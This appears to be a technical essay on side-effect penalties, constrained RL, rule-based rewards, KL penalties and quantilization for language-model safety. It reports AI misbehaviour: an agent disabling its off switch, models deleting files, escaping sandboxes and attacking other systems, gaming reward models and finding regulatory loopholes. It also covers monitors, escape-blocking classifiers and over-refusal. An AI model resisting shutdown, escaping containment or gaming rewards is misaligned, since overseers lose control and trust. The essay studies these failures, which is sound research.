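Penalizing only losses of options gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. An agent that escapes shutdown has more options than one that is off, so it incurs no penalty. In DeepMind's off-switch experiments, when impact was measured against a baseline in which the agent had never acted, the agent disabled the switch under penalties that counted only losses, but not under penalties that also counted gains. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged, however, that penalizing gains can hinder changes that people want.

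Defenders of the method can reply that it is useful because it is neutral. AUP is meant for cases where the designer has described the goal wrongly, and a measure that relied on the designer's values could contain the same mistake. The agent also still weighs the task reward against the penalty. It will break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds, because the penalty outweighs the benefit.

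This answers the objection for an agent with one well-understood task, but less convincingly for an assistant whose users want thousands of different changes, some of them large and irreversible. People usually know which changes they dislike, and a lab can ask them. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues considered using human feedback this way, but they doubted that it would teach an agent to avoid side effects in general and expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable. Labs used feedback anyway. RLHF was producing useful chatbots by 2022, and it can discourage any side effect that raters notice, without a separate formula for measuring impact. The doubt about generalization was still reasonable, since raters can't object to damage they don't see.

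### From grids to language-model agents

Two parts of the AUP formula have no ready equivalent for an agent built on a language model. One is the null action. A coding agent could do nothing by ending its turn, asking the user a question or waiting for a program to finish, and these have different consequences. Sending no message isn't a harmless default for every task, because stopping halfway through moving a database may be the most destructive option available.

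The other missing part is a way to estimate auxiliary values without much computation. Relative reachability in its exact form requires computing the reachability of every state from every other, which its inventors called intractable beyond gridworlds. AUP requires estimates of how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal after each action. In a gridworld, the agent learned these for 30 goals over a few thousand short episodes. For a coding agent, the state includes the file system, the conversation and perhaps a network of other machines. Thirty goals would require sixty estimates at every step, thirty for the action and thirty for doing nothing, and each would have to predict how well the model would do on a whole new task. A single auxiliary goal, as in SafeLife, would cut this to two estimates, but nobody in these papers tried to learn even one such value for a language model.

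An impact measure adds a penalty to the reward, and an agent can train on that penalty as it would on any other part of the reward. The difficulty is calculating the penalty with a reasonable amount of compute.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the shape of AUP and replaced the expensive parts. Their system doesn't train the agent. It chooses among actions that the agent has already proposed, and scores each action $a$ as

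$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_{i}\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

$U$ is the agent's own estimate of usefulness, and $a_0$ is a cautious fallback that the designers choose. The scores $q_i$ come from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. After each choice, the system receives $\ell_t$, which is 1 if the outcome was bad and 0 otherwise. It then updates the penalty using $\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the rate of bad outcomes that the designers will tolerate. With $\eta=0.3$ and a 10% target, a bad outcome raises $\lambda$ by 0.27 and a good one lowers it by 0.03. Nine good outcomes therefore cancel one bad one, so the rate of bad outcomes settles near 10%.

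The researchers tested this on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and about half of the most thorough patches contained a deliberate flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches after seeing only a few files from the project. The minimal patch served as the fallback.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
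|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Calibrated penalty, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always the minimal one | 0% | 12.0% |

The system hit its target and let flawed patches through in 9.7% of cases, but the share of issues it solved fell sharply from 29.0%. It solved 3.3 percentage points more of the issues than always choosing the minimal patch did. The drop somewhat overstates the loss, since a flawed patch can pass the project's tests and count as a solution. However, the system was told after every choice in the experiment whether the patch was flawed, and in ordinary use that information may arrive late or never.

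The calibration does fix a weakness of AUP. Overman and Bayati compared the two in a gridworld where an agent could harm more animals in summer than in winter, and no fixed $\lambda$ suited both seasons. In a 70-step summer run, AUP with a fixed $\lambda$ did more harm than the calibrated version (88 against 61) and stood still for longer. In winter it did less harm (19 against 55) but at one point waited for 33 steps in a row, against 12 for the calibrated version.

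The new scores also change what the penalty measures, because they are overseers' opinions of a patch rather than estimates of what the agent could still achieve afterwards. The original argument about keeping options open therefore no longer applies. The penalty still uses the absolute difference, so a patch that the overseers consider safer than the fallback receives the same penalty as one they consider less safe by the same amount.

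### Training against particular side effects

Labs did address side effects in training. During the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and OpenAI rewarded the model for not reverting them. Destructive actions remained a problem in 2026. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, deleted files that it should not have, and OpenAI then trained further against destructive actions.

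Labs have therefore trained at least one frontier model to avoid a side effect, but they have not reported training one with a general measure of impact. The reward for GPT-5.3-Codex concerned one recognizable event, which a program can detect by comparing two versions of a file, without a null action or auxiliary goals. This training also improves the product, because programmers may stop using a coding agent that loses their work, so it is closer to absorption than to cost-only adoption.

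Specific rewards cover only what someone thought to include. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tried to make the rules broader by labelling every tool according to whether it only reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email or placing an order. The agent had to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. The paper cites relative reachability as a forerunner, but its method relies on a person to classify each tool's effects in advance instead of a formula to calculate them.

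Training on examples of this kind raised the task success of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task. Its tendency to ask for confirmation carried over only partly to tools it had not seen. Models whose tool descriptions left out the labels had apparently learned to ask based on the names of particular tools. This partly supports the 2018 worry about generalization, although results from a small model may not hold for a frontier one.

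Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, looked at how to put penalties for specific actions into the training loop. The baseline in that loop is now often the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task, so if every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the baseline and the model learns nothing. A penalty can still separate the attempts, since some will have included a forbidden action and others not. If $O$ is the reward for the outcome and $\Phi$ a score for the path taken, with weight $\beta$, the spread of rewards within the group is

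$$\mathrm{Var}(O+\beta\Phi)=\mathrm{Var}(O)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)+2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

When all attempts fail, only the middle term is left, so the path score supplies the entire training signal.

The researchers wrote explicit rules that a program could check, penalized each violation at the action that caused it, and gave credit for the compliant alternative. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out with real shell commands. Violations fell from 3.71 per episode with outcome rewards alone to 0.66 with the penalty added. Task success was 12.2% without the penalty and 9.7% with it, a difference within the noise. Both success rates are too low to show whether a capable agent would have lost performance. The model took about three times as many productive actions as before, so it had not avoided violations simply by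 doing nothing.

The penalty worked only alongside the outcome reward. In an experiment on mathematical proofs, the researchers penalized failed proof steps and gave no reward for finishing. The success rate fell to almost zero in all three training runs, because the model could avoid the penalty by attempting nothing. This corresponds to the right-hand end of the range in the worked example, where $\lambda$ is so large that the task reward hardly counts. Adding the outcome reward does not always prevent this. When the researchers applied generic rules such as "confirm before calling" to airline customer service, the model learned to avoid risky calls altogether, including calls that customers needed.

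A general impact measure would be especially likely to discourage useful work, because almost everything a useful agent does changes something. A rule against one destructive command leaves the agent many other ways to finish its task.

### Penalizing harm to people outside the task

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied side effects that arise when agents help each other. Two language-model agents worked in the same code repository, and one needed changes to files that the other owned. The proper route was to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer stopped responding, and the owner then often made the change as a favour. In some tasks, called traps, the obvious change broke software belonging to a third team that took no part in the conversation, although a safe alternative always existed.

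The researchers penalized the harm in the prompt, without training the model. They told the agents that everyone would lose 10 points for each of an absent team's tests that failed, the same number an agent earned for passing one of its own tests. The share of favours on trap tasks that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also completed favours on fewer tasks, 70.5% instead of 77.5%.

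With the penalty, some agents found a better way to help. In one task, the owner had raised a page-size limit for every service in the repository without the penalty. With it, the agents added a separate setting for the one service that needed it. But in another task, where the owner had made a safe change without the penalty, with it the owner only approved the proposal and did not edit the file.

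The agents under the penalty also received reports of the points they had lost, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the information. When an automatic check told the agents which edit had broken which test, with no points at stake, the share of favours that caused harm fell to 20.7%, and the agents helped on 87.0% of tasks. Multiplying the two rates gives harmful favours on about 34% of tasks by default, 17% with the penalty and 18% with the feedback. The feedback prevented nearly as much harm as the penalty and left the agents more willing to help, so it would suit a company that sells their help better.

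## Why did constrained reinforcement learning stay marginal for language models?

An impact penalty needs a weight, and a bad choice makes the agent either reckless or idle. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead states how much harm is tolerable, and the training algorithm finds the weight. OpenAI proposed constrained reinforcement learning in 2019 as the standard framework for training agents safely, and researchers at Peking University adapted it to language models in 2023, with good results. But the safety training that OpenAI has since described in detail uses a single reward that includes safety.

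### A limit instead of a fixed price

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. A constrained one adds cost functions, which score what the designer wants to avoid, and a limit for each. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect and $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ its expected cost of type $i$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i \text{ for every } i.$$

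The Lagrangian method turns a limit into a price $\lambda$. The algorithm trains the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, measures how much cost the policy now incurs, and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big).$$

The penalty weight rises while the limit is broken and falls otherwise, at a rate set by $\eta$. Overman and Bayati's calibrated penalty adjusts in the same way, but here the weight affects the training itself.

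OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the difference between a fixed penalty and a constraint with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose that each trip pays 1, and that fast driving completes 10 trips a day with 0.5 collisions while careful driving completes 8 with 0.1. With a fixed fine of 3, fast driving scores 8.5 and careful driving 7.7, so the car learns to drive fast. Suppose instead that collisions are limited to 0.2 a day and the fine adjusts with step size $\eta=2$. While the car drives fast, the fine rises by 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 at each update, until it passes 5 and careful driving scores higher. If the pay per trip later doubles, the fine has to exceed 10 to have the same effect. A fixed fine of 6 would then be too low, but the adjustable fine would keep rising until it passed 10.

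Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, that fixed penalties have two problems. Nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training, and even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not keep the agent safe while it learns. The Lagrangian method handles the first problem better than the second. In the example, the car keeps driving fast through four rounds of training before the penalty is high enough, because the method adjusts the penalty only in response to collisions that have already happened.

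### Safe exploration and Safety Gym

Safety Gym was a set of 18 simulated environments for measuring how much damage an agent does while performing a task. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push an object among obstacles, and it incurs a cost, separate from its reward, whenever it hits one. Ray and colleagues compared algorithms on the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost throughout training. Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms beat a more elaborate method that Achiam had helped to invent, so the best technique tested was also a simple one. OpenAI published the code.

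Most successes of reinforcement learning had come from simulators, where a bad action has no real consequences. Ray and colleagues based their case for constrained reinforcement learning on the expectation that this would change. They thought people and other complex systems would prove too hard to simulate, so training would move into the real world, where mistakes would matter.

They also answered an objection from within safety research that constraints only move the alignment problem, because a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. They replied that human judgements can train a cost function just as they train a reward model. A learned rule against striking people should also carry over between tasks, whereas a reward for assembling one kind of widget probably won't. OpenAI listed combining constraints with human preferences as one of three open problems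 when it released Safety Gym.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied that combination to language models. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Workers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when asked for a single overall preference.

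The team trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness comparisons. Comparisons show only that one answer is worse than another, so they don't set a zero point for the scores, and a limit on $C$ needs one. The team therefore also used the safe and unsafe marks to train $C$ to give harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

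Dai and colleagues would have liked to require $C(y,x)\le 0$ for every answer $y$ to every prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee that, so they settled for a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)]+d\le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. This is a large concession. Ninety-nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +50 average −0.49, which satisfies the limit at $d=0$ even though one answer was terrible.

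The team put Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through three rounds of labelling and training, and from the second round added prompts that researchers had written to break the model's defences. The share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because Alpaca had plenty of room to improve on both counts and some of the test prompts came from the same sessions as the attack prompts used in training.

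The better test of the constraint is a comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's judgment. A finer search might have closed some of the gap, but it would have needed a training run for every weight. The practical attraction of a weight that adjusts itself is that it avoids those runs.

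### Small models and few signs of use

Later researchers have changed nearly every part of this method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains against a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then runs a statistical safety test on the finished model. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also take images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model writes, without changing its parameters.

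The models in these experiments have stayed small. The work on high-confidence limits used models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and *Safe RLHF-V* used models of about 7 billion. In August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* used a single graphics card to test a constrained method on a language model with 70 million parameters. It took its reward and cost models from the Peking University project.

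Heavy computing requirements may have discouraged university groups from using constrained reinforcement learning, but they are a poor explanation for large labs. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for requiring three trained models (reward, cost and the language model itself), which take a lot of memory and computation. But OpenAI also runs separate graders for safety and helpfulness. The labs also had people who knew the method. Achiam went on to co-write OpenAI's 2024 paper on rule-based rewards, and Amodei now runs Anthropic. A lab could be using constrained training without saying so, but the two methods that OpenAI has described work differently.

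### OpenAI's alternatives

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started from the trouble with human safety labels. Some annotators, for example, preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. The team instead wrote short statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user, and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. These probabilities $\phi_i$ adjust the ordinary helpfulness reward for prompt $p$ and answer $c$:

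$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ to sets of four answers to the same prompt: an ideal one, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content. They chose weights that make the total reward rank these answers in the right order. This fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and the researchers could then check the ranking on other examples before starting the expensive reinforcement learning. They labelled only 518 answers by hand.

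Human evaluators compared three versions of a large model:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Mu and colleagues preferred the rule-based version because it had the best balance between avoiding unsafe answers and answering harmless requests, as measured by the F1 score. That score lets gains on one make up for losses on the other. A fixed limit on unsafe answers rules out that tradeoff. A lab that had set the limit at 1% would have had to reject the rule-based version and take the version with human labels, which refused about 15% of harmless requests.

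A year later, OpenAI used a different formula for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, wanted to replace training that taught models to either comply or refuse. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had fully answered a technically worded question about igniting fireworks material, then refused a blunter request for the same information. The new training judges the answer instead of the apparent intent of the question. One grader scores its safety $s$ from 0 to 1, another its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, and the reward is

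$$r=h\cdot s.$$

A response with a severe violation has $s=0$ and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A model can also be rewarded for helping indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, in part by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. The new training made answers safer on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, kept safety about the same on openly malicious ones, and made the model more helpful. Because it also improved the product, this safety method comes closer to becoming a capability technique than most refusal training does.

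### What a single reward gives up

For any fixed $\lambda$, the Lagrangian objective is a single reward, $r-\lambda c$, plus a constant from the limit $d$ that doesn't affect which behaviour scores best. The constraint adds an automatic search for $\lambda$. A lab that tests its models constantly can do that search by hand, by training a model, counting unsafe answers and refusals, and changing the weights or the rules. A person can also take into account complaints, new policies and commercial considerations that no cost function includes.

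Yuan and colleagues say they aim to be as helpful as possible within the constraints of the safety policy, but the product $h\cdot s$ does not enforce a limit. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 1 but contains a severe violation one time in twenty, while a general answer has a helpfulness of 0.8 and never contains one. The average reward is 0.95 for the detailed answer and 0.8 for the general one, so training favours the detailed answer. Under a limit of one violation in a hundred, the model could give the detailed answer at most a fifth of the time.

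The lab therefore loses an explicit limit on harm that holds however high the reward is. In Safe RLHF, the limit was weaker than it sounds because it applied only to average harm, and the cost model classified only about 86% of answers correctly by the third round. For a chatbot, it was reasonable to give up such a guarantee in exchange for finer control over refusals.

Raising the penalty also does little against behaviour that the cost function misses. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulations, as they stood before officials closed known loopholes. They trained a model to score well under each set of rules without asking it to look for loopholes, and its strategies matched 61% of the fixes that the real institutions later made. They then multiplied every penalty by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties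 delayed the model's first loophole but barely changed how many it found, and it still found most of them at a factor of 20.

The likely explanation is that a good loophole follows the letter of the rules and so avoids the penalized events. Liu and colleagues tested only fixed multipliers, but an adjustable multiplier would probably have done no better, because a loophole that avoids those events doesn't violate the constraint, and the multiplier rises only when the constraint is violated. This supports the old objection that constraints move the problem of specifying goals without solving it.

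### When exploration stopped being harmless

The forecast behind Safety Gym was wrong for chat, because labs had little need for safe exploration while models could only produce text. A chatbot in training can write something dreadful, but a grader gives it a low score and no user reads it. Mu and colleagues even generated forbidden answers on purpose, to fit the weights in their reward function.

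Agents that run code and use networks are an exception, because their actions have effects before anyone grades them. In the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026, its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents needed only the misconfigured connection. A sandbox can therefore fail because the agent breaks out of it or because someone sets it up badly. These incidents happened during tests, but models in training use similar tools, and both companies treated their training as exposed to the same risk.

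Training can also make an agent more willing to cross boundaries. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulated versions of the summer's incidents, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not go as far in the same simulations.

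OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared each kind of work separately. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, making it the second leading lab to disclose such a pause. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

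### Containment or constrained learning?

The companies used the time mostly for containment. OpenAI tightened isolation and network controls and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. It also expanded its monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are then expected to stop the activity unless they can show that the alarm was false. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses were meant to give it time to harden its sandboxes and deploy real-time monitoring (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

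Both companies also changed the reward used in training. OpenAI said it was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more tasks, and Anthropic repaired environments that rewarded cheating. In their accounts, neither company mentions a limit on the expected amount of unwanted behaviour or a penalty weight that adjusts to enforce such a limit.

One of Anthropic's measures does belong to the wider tradition of safe exploration. For its tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects escape attempts, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It then added a similar classifier to its training environments, modified so that the model would have no incentive to learn to evade it. Ray and colleagues had listed earlier research on blocking or correcting an agent's unsafe actions as it learns. Anthropic has in effect taken up the same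 problem as Safety Gym, but it blocks unsafe actions instead of penalizing them.

A block is the better tool for this kind of failure. A Lagrangian penalty rises only after violations have occurred, and a limit on the average accepts some rate of them. Accepting some violations makes sense for dented cars but not for break-ins at other companies. However, a block works only if something recognises the attempt in time, and it doesn't change the agent's willingness to try. In the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment its primary lever against misaligned behaviour, though it also deploys monitoring broadly.

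Containment is also expensive. OpenAI said that the new security standards had added great cost and delays to its frontier research. In 2019, it suggested that a barrier around a factory robot would keep nearby workers safe, but warned that such simple physical measures would not always be possible for more general systems.

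## Is the KL penalty a form of mild optimisation that labs did adopt?

Impact measures and cost limits both require somebody to describe harm, in a formula or through examples. Mild optimisation avoids this by limiting how hard a system pursues its objective, so that mistakes in the objective do less damage. The KL penalty that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT works in a similar way, by discouraging the model from drifting away from a reference model. Some people in AI safety regard it as an accidental version of quantilization, an earlier proposal from their field.

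### How quantilization limits harm

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. An ordinary maximizer chooses the action with the highest score, which may score well only because the designer forgot something. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI system that has to reduce cancer. The system could score well by causing another fatal illness, but people almost never choose such plans, so a quantilizer would rarely choose one either.

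Let $D(y)$ be the trusted probability of output $y$. The quantilizer ranks outputs by score, takes them from the top until their trusted probabilities add up to $q$, and samples among these in proportion to $D$. No output can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If $c(y)$ is the harm that an output causes, and is never negative, the expected harm of the quantilizer $Q_q$ obeys

$$\sum_y Q_q(y)\,c(y)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_y D(y)\,c(y).$$

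With $q=0.1$, expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. The limit holds even though nobody has written down $c$.

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on harm never being negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee fails if true performance can be far better than the score as well as far worse. A trusted distribution whose average harm is zero might combine very good ordinary actions with very bad high-scoring ones, and the quantilizer would keep only the bad ones. The guarantee also covers only a single choice. An agent that makes 20 choices in a row with $q=0.1$ could make one particular sequence $10^{20}$ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, and MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

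Carey tested quantilizers, which imitated only the best-scoring human demonstrations, in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, and an agent that maximized the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizer in all three tasks. But imitating all the demonstrations did slightly better than quantilizing in two of them, and in the robot task only the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ clearly beat plain imitation.

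### The KL penalty and its optimum

For a single prompt, RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_0$ the reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence. It averages, over the outputs that the new model writes, the logarithm of how much likelier each has become.

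*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ enforces that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\mu=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and collecting everything that is the same for all outputs into a constant $Z$, gives

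$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy under the KL penalty is the reference model with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The smaller the penalty coefficient $\beta$, the more a given difference in reward changes the outputs' relative probabilities.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta=1$, the best policy is exactly the reference model's distribution of texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

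On this reading, the penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, so a model rewarded for good poems would write the same poem every time. Bayes' rule takes the evidence as given, which is a problem for safety. With $\beta=1$, the formula treats a reward of 5 instead of 0 as evidence at odds of 148 to 1, whether the reward is right or wrong.

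### A worked example

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. The ordinary answer gets a reward of 0 and a better one gets 1. The third exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets 5.

| | Reference model | KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | KL penalty, $\beta=5$ | Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer (reward 0) | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Better answer (reward 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
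| Exploit (reward 5) | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 2.30 |

With $\beta=1$, the three weights are 0.90, 0.09 × 2.72 = 0.24 and 0.01 × 148.4 = 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.63, gives the probabilities. The quantilizer keeps the exploit and the better answer, whose reference probabilities add up to 0.1, and multiplies each of those probabilities by ten.

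A weight of 5 looks safer than the quantilizer only because the flaw in the reward is small. If the exploit scored 50 instead of 5, its probability with $\beta=5$ would rise from 0.03 to more than 0.99. The quantilizer would still give it 0.10, because it uses the scores only to rank the answers. The KL penalty makes an output $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$ times as likely as before, and only a bound on the reward limits that ratio.

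The last row of the table shows why limiting the KL divergence isn't enough. The quantilizer is further from the reference model than the policy with $\beta=1$, yet it chooses the exploit far less often. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay within the limit even when nearly all of its divergence comes from one exploit. A quantilizer has to spread the change over at least a fraction $q$ of what the reference model would have done.

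Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy for this kind of guarantee. In the example, a quantilizer with a looser $q$, chosen so that it also gives the exploit a probability of 0.56, would earn an average reward of 3.26, more than the 2.92 that the KL policy earns with the same worst-case increase in harm.

The KL penalty is easier to train with than a quantilizer, however. It can be subtracted from the reward to give $r(y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for small, fully specified environments, which doesn't cover language models.

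Still, a rough version is simple. An engineer could sample 100 answers, keep the ten with the highest scores and pick one at random. OpenAI already sampled and scored answers this way with its mathematics verifiers, but kept only the top one. When the score is mostly right, a random pick from the top ten is usually worse than the top answer, and that loss of quality is probably a bigger obstacle than the engineering.

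### Where the penalty came from

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a KL penalty to improve networks that composed melodies and designed drug-like molecules. The networks first learned from data and then trained on hand-made rewards, such as rules of music theory. The penalty preserved what the networks had learned from the data and kept their output varied. The researchers were also concerned about bad rewards, because hand-made ones often "cannot be fully trusted". They traced the method to KL control, a branch of control theory.

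Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI adopted the penalty from that work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They said it kept outputs varied, coherent and on topic, and stopped the policy from moving too far from the kind of text on which the reward model was valid. In one task, people judged only whether the continuation of a story was positive and happy, so the researchers relied on the penalty for everything else.

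For the story tasks, the team adjusted $\beta$ automatically to hold the KL divergence near a target. This resembles the self-adjusting penalty weight in constrained reinforcement learning, except that the limit was on drift from the reference model rather than on harm. For happy continuations, the target was 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). This is a loose limit, because it would let the trained model always produce an output that the reference model would produce once in 22,000 attempts.

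The penalty also did little about errors in the human judgements themselves. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize news articles, it copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons. The team suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copying, because that was quick. The original model had already copied some of the time, so copying more often probably added little to the KL divergence.

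Calling the KL penalty "disguised quantilization" is therefore only half right. Both papers gave unreliable rewards as a reason for the penalty, so its role as mild optimisation was deliberate, but it lacks quantilization's defining cap on individual outputs. It is less clear whether the penalty counts as a safety method at all. Ziegler and colleagues presented learning rewards from people as a way to make reinforcement learning "practical and safe", and the penalty guards against a form of reward hacking in which a policy leaves the range where its reward is valid. This qualifies it as a safety method under the convention used here, although keeping text readable was at least as important a reason for the penalty.

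### How far can a policy drift before it gets worse?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured how reward model scores change as a policy moves away from its starting point. They needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept improving after the gold score had started to fall, a pattern they called overoptimization.

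For reinforcement learning, the gold reward fits a simple formula. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, then

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gold reward peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and is back at its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times larger. In terms of KL divergence, a policy that drifts about 7.4 times as far as the best point has lost everything it gained. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, for example, the peak comes at 7.4 nats and the gain is gone at 55.

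*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. But nobody can use the formula to work out the best distance in advance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference labels but found no explicit law for its effect.

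These results are better evidence for limiting drift than for the penalty itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) draws on the finding that an explicit KL penalty raises the proxy reward at a given KL distance but not the true reward. An engineer could get much the same benefit by stopping training early.

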